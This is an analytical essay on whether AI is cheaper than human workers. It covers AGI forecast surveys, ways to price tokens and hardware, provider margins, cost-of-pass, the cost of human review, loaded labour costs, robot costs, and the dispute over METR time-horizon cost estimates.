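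The panel's dates are no earlier than those from the stricter survey wording. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave the same 80% and a date of 2047. Together, the experts' medians imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so a 50% chance would come some years later. The panel's definition sets a higher standard of skill, and waiting for a majority to agree adds some delay. Even so, one might expect a date well before 2047, because the definition excuses machines from physical work and lets them cost five times as much as people.

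| Survey question | Cost condition | Work covered | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Cheaper than human workers | Every task | 2047 |
| FAOL, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Cheaper than human workers | Every occupation | 2116 |
| Human-level machine intelligence, 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | None | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| HLMI, 49 people asked again in 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | Cheaper than human workers | Every task | 2076 |
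| HLMI, 2025 (AI Futures Project) | None | Every cognitive task | 2030 |
| AGI, 2026 experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | At most five times the cost of human labour | 90% of non-physical tasks | 2050, if before 2100 |

None of these surveys varied the cost clause at random, giving half the sample "better" and the other half "better and more cheaply" with everything else the same. In 2023 Grace and colleagues did randomly assign old and new versions of two questions, but not of the HLMI definition. In one of these tests, adding an example to the definition of AI safety research didn't change people's answers.

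Without such a test, nobody can say how many years the clause adds to the forecasts, if any. The 2047 date may be researchers' considered view of when AI will become cheaper than people, but it could equally be their view of when AI will become good enough, if they overlooked the price. The surveys also don't show that respondents ignore cost, since some may have thought about it and concluded that a machine able to do everything would be cheap to run.

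### Old answers and newer events

Grace's *FAQ* (2025), a post on the survey's methods, says that a fourth round was run in 2024 and that results would follow soon, but the AI Impacts blog listed no post with those results as of May 2026. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported another survey of AI researchers that November. Its headline finding was that more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, which is a policy opinion, not a forecast.

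The most recent published HLMI and FAOL dates therefore come from October 2023, and AI has changed a great deal since. Researchers have sometimes expected progress too soon. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the 2016 respondents expected about four of the survey's milestones to be reached by the start of 2022, and only two were. Since then most errors have come from underestimating progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three standard tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most, while AI experts did better but were "still too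 slow".

Even the 2026 panel had trouble keeping up with AI progress. In the spring, experts predicted that the best AI would have a time horizon of 3.4 hours at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on May 8, three days before the survey closed.

The Millennium Prize forecast, in which the 2023 respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a problem of that kind by 2050, is also out of date. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). Two months later, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November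 2026).

The Navier–Stokes result meets the survey's test for single tasks, whatever it cost, because a well-resourced laboratory produced it in under a year. It is harder to say whether it also met the "more cheaply" standard. If all the agents ran throughout, they used 880,000 agent-hours, which could be priced. But mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades without solving it, so there is no cost of a human solution to compare with that price.

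## What has to be counted on each side of the comparison?

Both sides of a cost ratio depend on which costs the analyst chooses to include. Kwa and colleagues, for example, compared the cost of the AI's tokens with a salary. Including failed runs, checking, benefits or office space would change the result, and for some tasks these items cost far more than the tokens.

### Two ways to price a run

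A customer's bill for one attempt is the number of tokens of each kind multiplied by the price of that kind:

C = (new input × price) + (cached input × price) + (output × price)

*Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), a study of the written instructions that agents work from, uses this method. Some providers also charge to store input in the cache.

*TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test in which agents work with an archive of scanned financial records, reports enough detail to rebuild a bill. These are the averages for Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model:

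| Kind of token | Tokens per attempt | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 3,000 | $4.00 | $0.01 |
| Input stored in the cache | 150,000 | $5.00 | $0.75 |
| Input reread from the cache | 2,310,000 | $0.20 | $0.46 |
| Output | 16,100 | $20.00 | $0.32 |

The parts add up to $1.54, and the reported average is $1.56 because of rounding. Rereading accounts for 93% of the tokens but only 30% of the cost. If rereading had been billed at the full input price, the attempt would have cost about $10. Caching had a similar effect in *When Do Agents Help?* (2026), a study of agents that match classical texts with their translations, where the agent's usage cost $2.03 and would have cost about $8.30 without caching.

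According to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), input tokens make up most of the cost when agents write code, and the total varies widely even between runs on the same problem. Runs that used more tokens didn't succeed more often. Longer jobs also use far more tokens than the financial questions did. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), agents converted neuroscience data so that other researchers could use it, and the median attempt used between 5.5 million and 25 million tokens, depending on the agent and its instructions.

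The other route starts from the hardware:

C = g · r / u

Here g is the number of chip-hours the task uses, r is the hourly price of a chip, and u is the share of paid-for hours in which the chip is busy. Suppose a task uses 0.2 chip-hours on chips that rent for $3 an hour. It costs $0.60 if the chips are always busy and $1.20 if they are busy half the time, because someone has to pay for the idle hours.

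DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published figures for one day in early 2025 that can be used to calculate both the hardware cost of its models' work and what that work would have sold for. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* lists the hardware cost as $87,072, assuming $2 an hour for each chip, which works out to about 43,500 chip-hours, or 1,800 chips running all day. The Decoder reported that the models read 608 billion tokens that day, 56.3% of them from a cache, and wrote 168 billion. DeepSeek's prices for R1, its reasoning model, were $0.14 per million cached input tokens, $0.55 per million new ones and $2.19 per million output tokens. At those prices, the day's work would have sold for about $562,000, nearly 6.5 times the hardware cost.

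The hardware figure is low partly because DeepSeek keeps its chips busy. At night, when fewer people use the models, it moves spare chips to research and training. If the chips had sat idle for an hour for every hour they worked, answering customers would have cost about $174,000 a day.

### Why the list price isn't the provider's cost

DeepSeek said its real revenue that day was "substantially lower" than $562,000 because its website and app were free, its other main model was cheaper and it gave discounts at night, as Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* reported. One company therefore had several prices for much the same work on a single day.

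Most providers don't publish their hardware costs, so outsiders have to estimate them. Goedecke, a software engineer, points out that when anyone can download and run a model, the companies hosting it compete on price, which should push the price close to the cost. The price for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is around 87 cents per million output tokens. A model sold only by its developer doesn't face that competition. The essay *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic earned a gross margin of more than 70% on Claude Opus 4.7, which sold for $5 per million input tokens. If that margin applied to input, a million input tokens would cost Anthropic less than $1.50.

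Subscriptions can push the price well below the provider's cost. SemiAnalysis bought every plan that Anthropic and OpenAI sell and worked out how much use each one allowed. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*, a $200 monthly plan for Claude allowed up to $8,000 of use at list prices, and a $200 ChatGPT plan allowed about $14,000. The usual estimate had been about $2,000, as Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'* noted. At a 70% margin on list prices, $8,000 of use would cost Anthropic around $2,400, or twelve times what the subscriber paid. Few subscribers use a plan to its limit, so the company may still make money on it. But two people comparing the same model with the same worker could get cost ratios that differ by a factor of 40 because one has a subscription and the other pays by the token.

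In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, calculated that this was about $2.08 of revenue for each dollar of computing, up from about 40 cents in early 2025. The figure fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, which Anthropic blamed mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, according to the research firm Sacra. The computing bill includes training new models, so the margin on serving customers should be higher than these figures suggest. Prices may also be only temporarily low. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reports that fierce competition has pushed AI companies to price aggressively at the expense of profits.

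An employer choosing between an AI and a person should use the price it would actually pay. For the survey milestones, which ask whether machines *could* do the work more cheaply, the provider's cost seems the better measure, because discounts and markups reflect a company's strategy rather than the technology. If Anthropic's margin is 70%, a task it sells for twice the human price costs it only 60% of the human price. Subsidised prices understate the provider's cost, so an AI that looks cheaper than a person may stop being so when the subsidy ends.

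### Failed attempts

An AI that costs $1 and succeeds one time in ten isn't a $1 solution. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, proposed a simple correction, which is to divide the cost of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds:

v = C / R

Let C be the average cost of one attempt and R the success rate. If attempts are independent, a correct answer takes 1/R attempts on average and so costs C/R. A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time therefore costs $10 per success. If the model never succeeds, the cost is infinite. R was estimated by running each model several times on the same problem.

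Counting the cost of failed attempts can change which model looks cheapest, though it doesn't in the results from *ShellBench* (2026). *ShellBench* tested AI agents on everyday tasks and found the three leading models almost level on quality. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% of attempts at $0.19 each, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9% at $0.83, and GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% at $1.10. Dividing the cost per attempt by the pass rate gives costs per success of about $0.31, $1.34 and $1.76. Astra passed slightly more often than Sol, but each of its successes cost nearly six times as much.

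Dividing the cost of an attempt by the average success rate can be badly misleading, though, when a model fails on the same problems every time. Erol and colleagues tested o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. It solved 77% of the problems at about two cents an attempt, so dividing the averages gives about 2.6 cents per success. But when they worked out the cost problem by problem, assuming that a human expert would take over whenever that was cheaper, the average came to $2.03. Almost all of that must have been the cost of the expert, since the model's attempts cost so little. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks were similar. It failed every time on about a third of the tasks in one range of lengths, so more retries would not finish them.

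The measure also leaves out the cost of recognising a correct answer. Erol and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that picked answers at random on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Each question has four options, so a correct answer takes four guesses on average, which cost $0.00021. The cheapest real model on the list, with human experts filling in where needed, cost $8.07 per question. The guesser is useless because a person who could pick out its correct answers wouldn't need it.

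One proposal is to add the other costs of an attempt to C, including checks by people or software, tool fees, waiting time, and a share of fixed costs such as training. Tools can matter a lot in research. If a task involves training a small model on eight chips for five hours, at $3 per chip per hour, one experiment costs $120, which may be far more than the cost of the tokens. A person doing the same task would need the chips too, so the experiment belongs on both sides of the comparison. The difference in cost changes only if one side needs more experiments than the other.

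### Instructing and checking

Human time usually costs more than tokens. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations to write tasks based on their own work, such as legal documents, spreadsheets and engineering designs. In the set analysed for cost, the average task took an expert 404 minutes, or $361 in wages. Reviewing an AI's version took an expert 109 minutes on average, or $86.

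Suppose the expert asks the AI once, reviews the result, and does the work personally if it isn't good enough. The expected cost is

a + c + (1 − s) · H

where a is the AI's cost per attempt, c is the cost of review, s is the success rate and H is the cost of having a person do the whole task. If the expert keeps asking until the result is good enough, the cost is

(a + c) / s

Both methods are cheaper than a person working alone when s is greater than (a + c)/H. On these tasks, even a free model has to succeed at least 24% of the time, because review alone costs $86 out of $361. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, did better than the human expert only 12.5% of the time, so using it would have raised the total cost even though it cost about one five-thousandth as much as the expert to run. GPT-5 won 39% of the time, and counting review and redoing reduced its cost advantage from 474 times to 1.18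 times with a single attempt.

That comparison is somewhat unfavorable to the AI, because Patwardhan and colleagues don't include the cost of reviewing a human's work, which employers often pay for too. They also count a draft as a failure whenever the expert's version was better, even if the draft was usable. On the other hand, they leave out the cost of disastrous mistakes, and their tasks come with complete instructions, which somebody has to write in real work.

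*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives an upper limit on how much AI can speed up a task. If a person spends P minutes writing instructions, L minutes waiting and V minutes checking, a task that takes H minutes by hand can be done at most H/(P + L + V) times faster, however good the model is. For example, if the instructions take 10 minutes and the checking takes 15, a two-hour task can be done at most 4.8 times faster, even with no waiting.

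People can avoid this limit by not checking, but then someone may have to deal with the errors later. Lijo imagines two analysts who have to write a one-page brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the AI's draft against the original documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, accepts it without checking and finishes in six. The second analyst looks much more productive until someone acts on the wrong figures. Whether a tool saves time overall depends on how long its errors take to deal with. If it saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it is worth using only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with.

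Checking AI output will probably remain necessary for a long time where mistakes are expensive. In Lijo's model, checking stops being worthwhile once the AI's error rate falls below a threshold that depends on how long errors take to find and repair. With an average of five minutes to find an error, ten to fix it and ten hours to deal with one that slips through, the threshold is about 0.85%. To be 95% confident that an AI is that reliable, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

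Software can do some of the checking, and it is much cheaper than people. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) tested AI critics, which review an agent's work so that the agent can revise it, on Terminal-Bench, a set of computing tasks. The agent succeeded 62.7% of the time at $0.47 per attempt with one critic, and 65.8% of the time at $0.62 with four. The extra critics raise the cost-of-pass, or cost per success, from $0.75 to $0.94. But if human review costs $25 per result, including it makes the cost per success fall from about $40.60 to $38.90. The more human review costs, the more it is worth spending on tokens to avoid a failure.

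Setting up the system is a separate cost that doesn't depend on how many tasks it does. Someone has to connect the AI to the company's files and software, test it and train the staff. A $20,000 set-up adds $200 per task if the system does 100 tasks, and $2 per task if it does 10,000.

### What an hour of a person's time costs

The hourly wage is the easiest figure to find and understates what an employer pays. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) gives official US averages for June 2026:

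| Workers | Wages per hour worked | Benefits per hour worked | Total | Benefits as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All private industry | $32.82 | $14.07 | $46.89 | 30.0% |
| Full-time, private industry | $36.97 | $17.03 | $54.00 | 31.5% |
| Part-time, private industry | $20.15 | $5.05 | $25.20 | 20.0% |
| State and local government | $40.67 | $25.78 | $66.45 | 38.8% |

Wages and benefits for a full-time private employee come to about 1.46 times the wage alone. The benefits already include paid leave, which costs $4.40 for each hour worked, so adding holidays separately would count them twice. The loaded labour cost also includes office space, equipment and managers' time.

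A professional who earns $60 an hour would cost about $88 with benefits at the full-time average, and perhaps $100 with overhead. If meetings, training and waiting for the next job leave only six hours of an eight-hour day for tasks, each hour of task work costs about $133. This is the same adjustment as dividing a chip's price by the share of time it is busy.

Published comparisons often leave these items out. The $143.61 an hour that Kwa and colleagues used, for instance, covers only salary. Adding benefits at the average share for full-time workers would raise it to about $210, though the share may differ for a highly paid engineer. Patwardhan and colleagues used median wages, which they thought probably understated what their experts would charge.

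Leaving out benefits matters much more in some comparisons than in others. If Patwardhan and colleagues had used wages plus benefits, GPT-5's 474-fold advantage on running costs alone would rise to nearly 700-fold, because only the human side of the ratio would change. Its 1.18-fold advantage after review and redoing would hardly change, because the reviewer's time would cost more too.

The comparison depends on whether a contractor or an employee would otherwise do the work. A contractor's rate has to cover insurance, holidays and the gaps between jobs, which an employer pays for on top of an employee's wage. A contractor who charges $90 an hour therefore looks more expensive than an employee who earns $60, but costs less if the employee's full cost is $100 an hour. The company can also stop paying a contractor when the work runs out. If an AI saves two hours of an employee's time, the employer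 doesn't benefit financially until it gives the employee other work or hires fewer people.

Wages also differ greatly between countries. Erol and colleagues repeated their analysis with Indian pay rates, which put the human cost of a question from the mathematics examination at between $2.84 and $4.55. The cheapest model was still o3-mini, but the order of the models behind it changed. Including the cost of human experts who took over when a model failed, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was cheaper than the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at the original rates ($2.85 a problem against $3.41), but R1 was cheaper at Indian rates ($0.84 against $1.29). An attempt by o1 cost 52 cents, compared with four for R1, and the additional problems o1 solved saved less money when a person could solve them for a few dollars each.

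### A two-hour task, worked through

Suppose a professional earns $60 an hour, has a loaded cost of $100 an hour, and takes two hours to write a report from a company's files. Having a person write the report costs $200.

The AI reads and stores 400,000 tokens of new material, rereads 10 million tokens from the cache and writes 100,000 tokens. At the prices in *TreasuryQA Bench* for Claude Opus 5.5, each of the three costs $2, so an attempt costs $6. The token count is within the usual range for the longer jobs in *Neurodata Without Boredom*. Suppose the AI succeeds 60% of the time, slightly less than the leading models in *ShellBench*. The professional spends 15 minutes reviewing each result and does the whole task again if the AI failed. The second column repeats the calculation for a professional whose pay and overhead are one fifth as high.

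| Item | Loaded cost of $100 an hour | Loaded cost of $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| **Person alone, 2 hours** | **$200** | **$40** |
| AI attempt | $6 | $6 |
| Review, 15 minutes | $25 | $5 |
| Redoing the 40% that fail | $80 | $16 |
| **Total with AI** | **$111** | **$27** |
| **Cost ratio** | **0.56** | **0.68** |

Counting only the tokens gives a ratio of 0.03 at the higher wage, which would make the AI about 33 times cheaper than a person. Using cost-of-pass raises the ratio to 0.05. When the costs of reviewing and redoing the work are included, the AI saves a bit less than half of what a person would cost.

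At the higher wage, the success rate determines the result. Redoing failed work accounts for $80 of the $111 total, and tokens account for $6. Free tokens would lower the total only to $105, while raising the success rate from 60% to 90% would lower it to $51.

The tokens matter more at the lower wage, because the cost of a person's time falls to a fifth and the price of tokens doesn't change. They make up 22% of the total, compared with 5% at the higher wage. Rearranging the earlier formula shows the most an attempt can cost before the AI stops being worthwhile:

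a < s · H − c

The limit is $95 at the higher wage and $19 at the lower wage. A $30 run, like the one in the earlier example with Claude Fable 5.2, would still save the first employer money, but the second would spend $51 in total on a task that a person does for $40.

The result also depends on who reviews the work. If a company uses low-paid staff for the report but a $100-an-hour manager has to review the AI's version, the AI route costs $47, which is more than the human route. If the manager also reviews the employee's work, the human route costs $65 and the AI route costs $57, including a review of the work that the employee redoes.

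Retrying would be cheaper than redoing the work by hand if the failures were random. With repeated attempts, each followed by a review, a success would cost about $52 at the higher wage and $18 at the lower one. The mathematics results suggest that some tasks would fail every time, so these figures are probably too low. Ten minutes spent writing instructions would add about $17 at the higher wage. A $20,000 set-up would pay for itself after about 225 reports at the higher wage, where the AI saves $89 on each, and after about 1,540 at the lower wage, where it saves $13.

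### The cost of a robot's hour

A robot's cost per hour has little to do with tokens. It is roughly

purchase price ÷ (years of life × hours worked a year) + yearly maintenance ÷ hours worked a year + supervisor's hourly cost ÷ robots per supervisor

plus electricity and the cost of running the AI that controls the robot. The $400,000 robot from the earlier example, working 4,000 hours a year for five years, costs $20 an hour to buy. If maintenance costs a tenth of the purchase price each year, it adds $10 an hour. If a technician with a loaded cost of $50 an hour looks after five robots, supervision adds another $10. With $2 an hour for the AI model, the total is $42 before electricity.

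The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the average cost of a full-time worker in leisure and hospitality, which includes hotels and restaurants, at $27.95 an hour, including benefits. A hypothetical cleaning robot that costs $42 an hour would be more expensive than that worker even if it worked just as fast. If it took twice as long as a person to clean a room, it would cost $84 for each hour of human work it replaced.

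Making the AI model free would reduce the robot's hourly cost only from $42 to $40. A cheaper machine would make much more difference. At a purchase price of $100,000, with annual maintenance still a tenth of that, the robot would cost $19.50 an hour, well below the cost of the hotel worker. Reliability would also make a large difference, because a robot that needed its own technician would cost $82 an hour at the original price. Robots cost less per hour in low-wage countries because technicians there are paid less, but this difference is small compared with the difference in the cost of the workers they would replace.

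Token prices therefore can't show that machines do "every task" more cheaply than people. GDPval, for example, covers only occupations in which at least 60% of the tasks are digital, and leaves out manual work. A test of HLMI would have to price physical tasks too. If the $400,000 robot could do only one specialised job, with 200 hours of work a year, its purchase price alone would come to $400 an hour. If it could do other work for the rest of the year, the same price would be spread over thousands of hours, so the cost of a physical task depends partly on how many other tasks the same machine can do.

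## Is AI cheaper than a person on the tasks it can do?

On computer tasks that an AI can complete, running it usually costs a small fraction of what a person would charge. People disagree about whether that advantage shrinks on longer tasks, and about how much of it remains once the cost of checking the AI's work is included. Most of the evidence on longer tasks comes from METR's software tasks.

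### Ord's hourly rate

METR's best-known chart shows the length of task that AI can complete growing exponentially, but it doesn't show the cost. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) that forecasters who extend the trend need to know the cost as well. Over seven years, models had grown about 4,000 times larger and come to generate about 100,000 times as many tokens on each task. Researchers had also made models far more efficient, so it wasn't clear how the cost of the best performance had changed.

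If the tasks AI can do get three times longer each year and the AI cost per task also triples, the ratio of AI cost to human cost stays the same. If the AI cost per task rises fivefold instead, the ratio goes up by two thirds every year. When AI first completed long tasks, few people would then pay the price, and forecasters would have to allow extra time for it to fall.

Ord calculated an hourly rate for AI by dividing the cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon by the length of that horizon in human working time. A model that costs $10 to run on a task that takes a person two hours has a rate of $5 an hour, even if the model finishes in ten minutes.

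METR's total spending couldn't supply the costs, because METR lets each agent keep spending until its results stop improving, and sometimes well past that point. Ord used a METR chart that plots the time horizon each model reaches at different levels of spending. His hourly rate at any point on a model's curve is

r(b) = b / h(b)

where b is the budget for each task and h(b) is the time horizon the model reaches with that budget. He marked two points on each curve. At the "sweet spot", r is as low as it gets. At the "saturation point", the curve has flattened so much that 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

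| Who does the work | Cost per hour of human work | Where on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | $0.40 | Sweet spot |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | $13 | Start of the final plateau |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | $13 | Tasks of about 45 minutes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | $120 | Tasks of two hours |
| o3 (OpenAI) | $40 | Sweet spot |
| o3 (OpenAI) | $350 | Its full horizon of 1.5 hours |
| Human software engineer | $120 | Best rate |

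At the task length where it failed half the time, o3 cost nearly three times as much as the engineer. Models with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. He argued that if they were, real-world use of AI agents would fall further and further behind METR's trend.

He was less confident about the OpenAI figures. He was puzzled that OpenAI's reasoning models cost so much more than models from Anthropic and xAI, and METR's page suggested that the OpenAI prices were estimates based on o1, an older model. He thought the true costs might be several times lower and advised against relying on the finding that these models cost as much as people. In another METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, the gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the rest was smaller. Ord also hadn't plotted hourly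 cost against release date, so his evidence for a rise over time was indirect and came from comparing a handful of models with different horizons.

### Individual runs

An analyst who replied to Ord in 2026 used METR's public records of individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. For each model, the analyst selected successful runs on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as the model's time horizon, or about 95 to 155 minutes for a two-hour horizon. The analyst then divided the estimated cost of each run by the cost of having a person do the same task.

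For recent frontier models, the median ratio of AI cost to human cost was about 3%. The ratio showed no upward trend, even though the models' time horizons had grown from minutes to hours. At Kwa and colleagues' rate for an engineer, a two-hour task costs $287, so a model at the median ratio would cost less than $9.

The cost of using AI for a task can rise steeply while remaining the same fraction of what a person would cost. A person paid about $144 an hour costs about $24 for a ten-minute task, and a model that costs 3% as much does it for 72 cents. If a later model does two-hour tasks for $8.60 each, its cost per task is 12 times higher but still about 3% of the person's. Many people count tokens or dollars per task, which doesn't separate this harmless growth from the growth relative to human cost that worried Ord.

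The analyst also checked whether progress depended on expensive runs by limiting what the AI could spend to a fixed share of the human cost. The chance that a run both succeeds and stays within the limit is

p(pass and affordable) = p(pass) × p(affordable, given a pass)

If a model passes 60% of tasks of a given length, and 90% of those passes are within the cost limit, it has a 54% chance of passing a task of that length within the limit. The "affordable" time horizon is the longest task length for which this chance is at least 50%.

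The analyst calculated affordable horizons with no spending limit and with limits of a quarter, an eighth and 1/32 of the human cost. The strictest limit allows about $9 for a two-hour task. Since 2024, all four horizons had doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months. If heavy spending had driven the progress, the horizon under the strictest limit should have grown more slowly than the unlimited one, but they grew at about the same rate.

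### Why the two methods disagree

The hourly rate and the cost ratio come from similar data, but the hourly rate divides the budget for one set of tasks by the length of a different set. Here is how that happens:

1. METR's chart sets a spending limit for every task and counts any run that hasn't finished within it as a failure.
2. A curve fitted to the results on tasks of all lengths gives the 50% time horizon at that limit.
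3. Raising the limit lets the model finish some expensive tasks that are much longer than its horizon. These successes lift the whole curve, so the horizon gets longer.
4. Dividing the limit by the horizon then gives the hourly rate. The limit had to be high enough for the longest tasks, but the horizon is much shorter than those tasks.

Suppose a model completes two-hour tasks for $3 each and some eight-hour tasks for $40 each. With a $10 limit, it fails all the eight-hour tasks, and the fitted horizon is 1.5 hours. With a $40 limit, it completes some of them, and the horizon rises to two hours. The model actually costs $1.50 an hour on the two-hour tasks and $5 an hour on the eight-hour ones, but dividing the $40 limit by the two-hour horizon gives $20 an hour.

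GPT-5's results follow this pattern. As its limit rose above $10, its horizon grew from about two hours towards 3.5 hours, mostly because it completed more tasks that take people four to 16 hours. Its successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but it needed a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon of that length on the chart.

Across several models, the analyst found that dividing the limit by the horizon overstated the median hourly cost of successful runs by 9 to 64 times. An error that varies this much can create a false trend. If two models each actually cost $1 an hour, one could appear to cost $9 and the other $64, as if costs had risen sevenfold.

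The analyst replaced the OpenAI prices, which had been estimated from o1, with market prices. A calculation similar to Ord's then gave hourly rates of $5 to $59. The highest of these is about half the human rate in Ord's table, so the finding that some models cost as much as people probably came largely from the estimated prices.

METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January and raised its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon by 55%. If the horizon rose by the same proportion at every budget, GPT-5's hourly rates would fall by about a third.

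The individual runs are better evidence of what a typical task costs. Ord's chart is still useful for a buyer who wants a model's best possible performance, since reaching the model's full horizon requires a large budget, even if few tasks use the whole budget.

METR (2026) later described a range of ways to compare agents with people, without recommending one. One of them divides the human cost of reaching a given score by the agent's cost of reaching it, which is the inverse of the cost ratio. This figure is the same at every score only when one cost curve is a constant multiple of the other. On the chart that Ord used, the human curve is nearly straight, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task, whereas the agents' curves flatten. A model can therefore be far cheaper than a person on short tasks and more expensive near its limit, so a single cost ratio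 can't describe it.

### What the 3% figure leaves out

The 3% median comes only from successful runs, and models may succeed mostly on cheap tasks. For example, out of ten tasks that each take a person two hours, five might need $5 of tokens each and the other five $500 each. If METR stopped every run at $50, the model would complete only the cheap ones, and its median cost ratio would be under 2%. The successful runs would not show that the other five tasks cost more to do with AI than with a person.

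The analyst acknowledged this problem and made two checks. The first added failed runs, which raised the median for three early OpenAI reasoning models (o1-preview, o1 and o3) but hardly changed it for most others. This check is weak because the amount a model spends before failing doesn't show how much it would have needed to succeed. The second check is better. It used each model's 80% time horizon, where most runs succeed, which reduces this kind of selection. Ratios stayed well below 1 there too, although o1-preview and o1 were noticeably more expensive.

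On successful runs, the ratio of AI cost to human cost fell as tasks got longer. Models pass few of the longest tasks, and those are probably the ones that are easy for an AI, so the analyst didn't conclude that AI is more efficient at long tasks.

An employer pays the average cost, not the median, and a few expensive runs raise the average. Using METR's data, Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that AI is about 30 times cheaper than people at the median, which is close to the 3% figure, but five to ten times cheaper on average, or 10% to 20% of human cost.

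The token costs are also approximate. METR's public data give only one token total for each run, so the analyst multiplied it by the average of the model's input and output prices. For the agent in *TreasuryQA Bench*, which mostly reread stored text at a low price, this method would give about $30 instead of $1.56. The analyst checked the method against a few runs with exact costs recorded by METR and found it reasonable, so METR's totals may not include as much rereading as that agent did. If they do, the true ratio is lower than 3%.

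The human cost may be overestimated, because METR timed people who were new to the project. If someone who knows the project works twice as fast, an AI-to-human cost ratio of 3% becomes 6%. For some tasks, METR had no reliable times and used expert estimates instead.

An AI can also pass METR's tests without finishing the job. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real software projects. Agents also did much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

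A worked example shows how much these problems could matter together. Suppose an engineer who knows the project could do a job in one hour, for $144, that would take METR's outsiders two hours. An AI attempt costs $9. Automatic tests reject half of the attempts, and a colleague spends 15 minutes ($36) reviewing each one that passes and rejects half of those. The engineer redoes everything that fails at either stage, which is three quarters of the jobs:

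$9 + (0.5 × $36) + (0.75 × $144) = $135

That is 94% of the cost of giving the job to the engineer in the first place. Even if tokens were free, the total would fall only to $126. If 80% of attempts passed the tests and the reviewer accepted nine out of ten of those, it would fall to about $78, or 54% of the engineer's cost. As with the company report priced earlier, the success rate affects the total much more than the running cost does.

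These results also come from older models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities of public models were also getting harder to measure. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours on its time-horizon tasks are unreliable, so extending the 3% figure to today's models involves some guesswork. If the figure still held, a 16-hour task that costs about $2,300 in human pay would cost about $69 to run.

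### Office work, after someone checks it

METR's tasks are scored automatically, unlike most office work, so checking the results costs almost nothing. The GDPval study by Patwardhan and colleagues shows how the saving changes when experts have to read the AI's output.

Running GPT-5 on those tasks cost about 76 cents an attempt, a cost ratio of 0.002, far lower than on METR's tasks. But the total cost, including the $86 review and redoing failed work, fell by a factor of only 1.18 if the expert took over after one failed attempt. If the expert kept asking GPT-5 to try again until the result was good enough, the total cost would fall by a factor of about 1.6, assuming each attempt had the same chance of success.

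Review costs also limit how much a better model could save. Even if the AI's work were always good enough, each task would still cost $87, so using the AI could be at most about 4.2 times cheaper. With one attempt per task, the model would have to succeed about 74% of the time to halve the cost.

Faster review would also help, but less. If experts needed half as long to judge GPT-5's work, the saving after one attempt would rise from a factor of 1.18 to about 1.4. A company that trusted the model enough to check only one result in ten would save more but would have to accept any failures in the other nine.

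### Physics calculations for under $3

Some expert work has answers that are much easier to check. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. Each has an answer, usually a number, that nobody could guess or look up. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and experts in neighbouring fields considerably longer.

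One of the problems concerns a quantity from the theory of how black holes lose information. To solve it, a physicist has to find an earlier paper on a similar case in five dimensions, adapt its equations to four, and write a program that solves them and handles the points where they break down. One of the earlier paper's authors needed about a day. Before AI agents were available, other experts would have needed several days.

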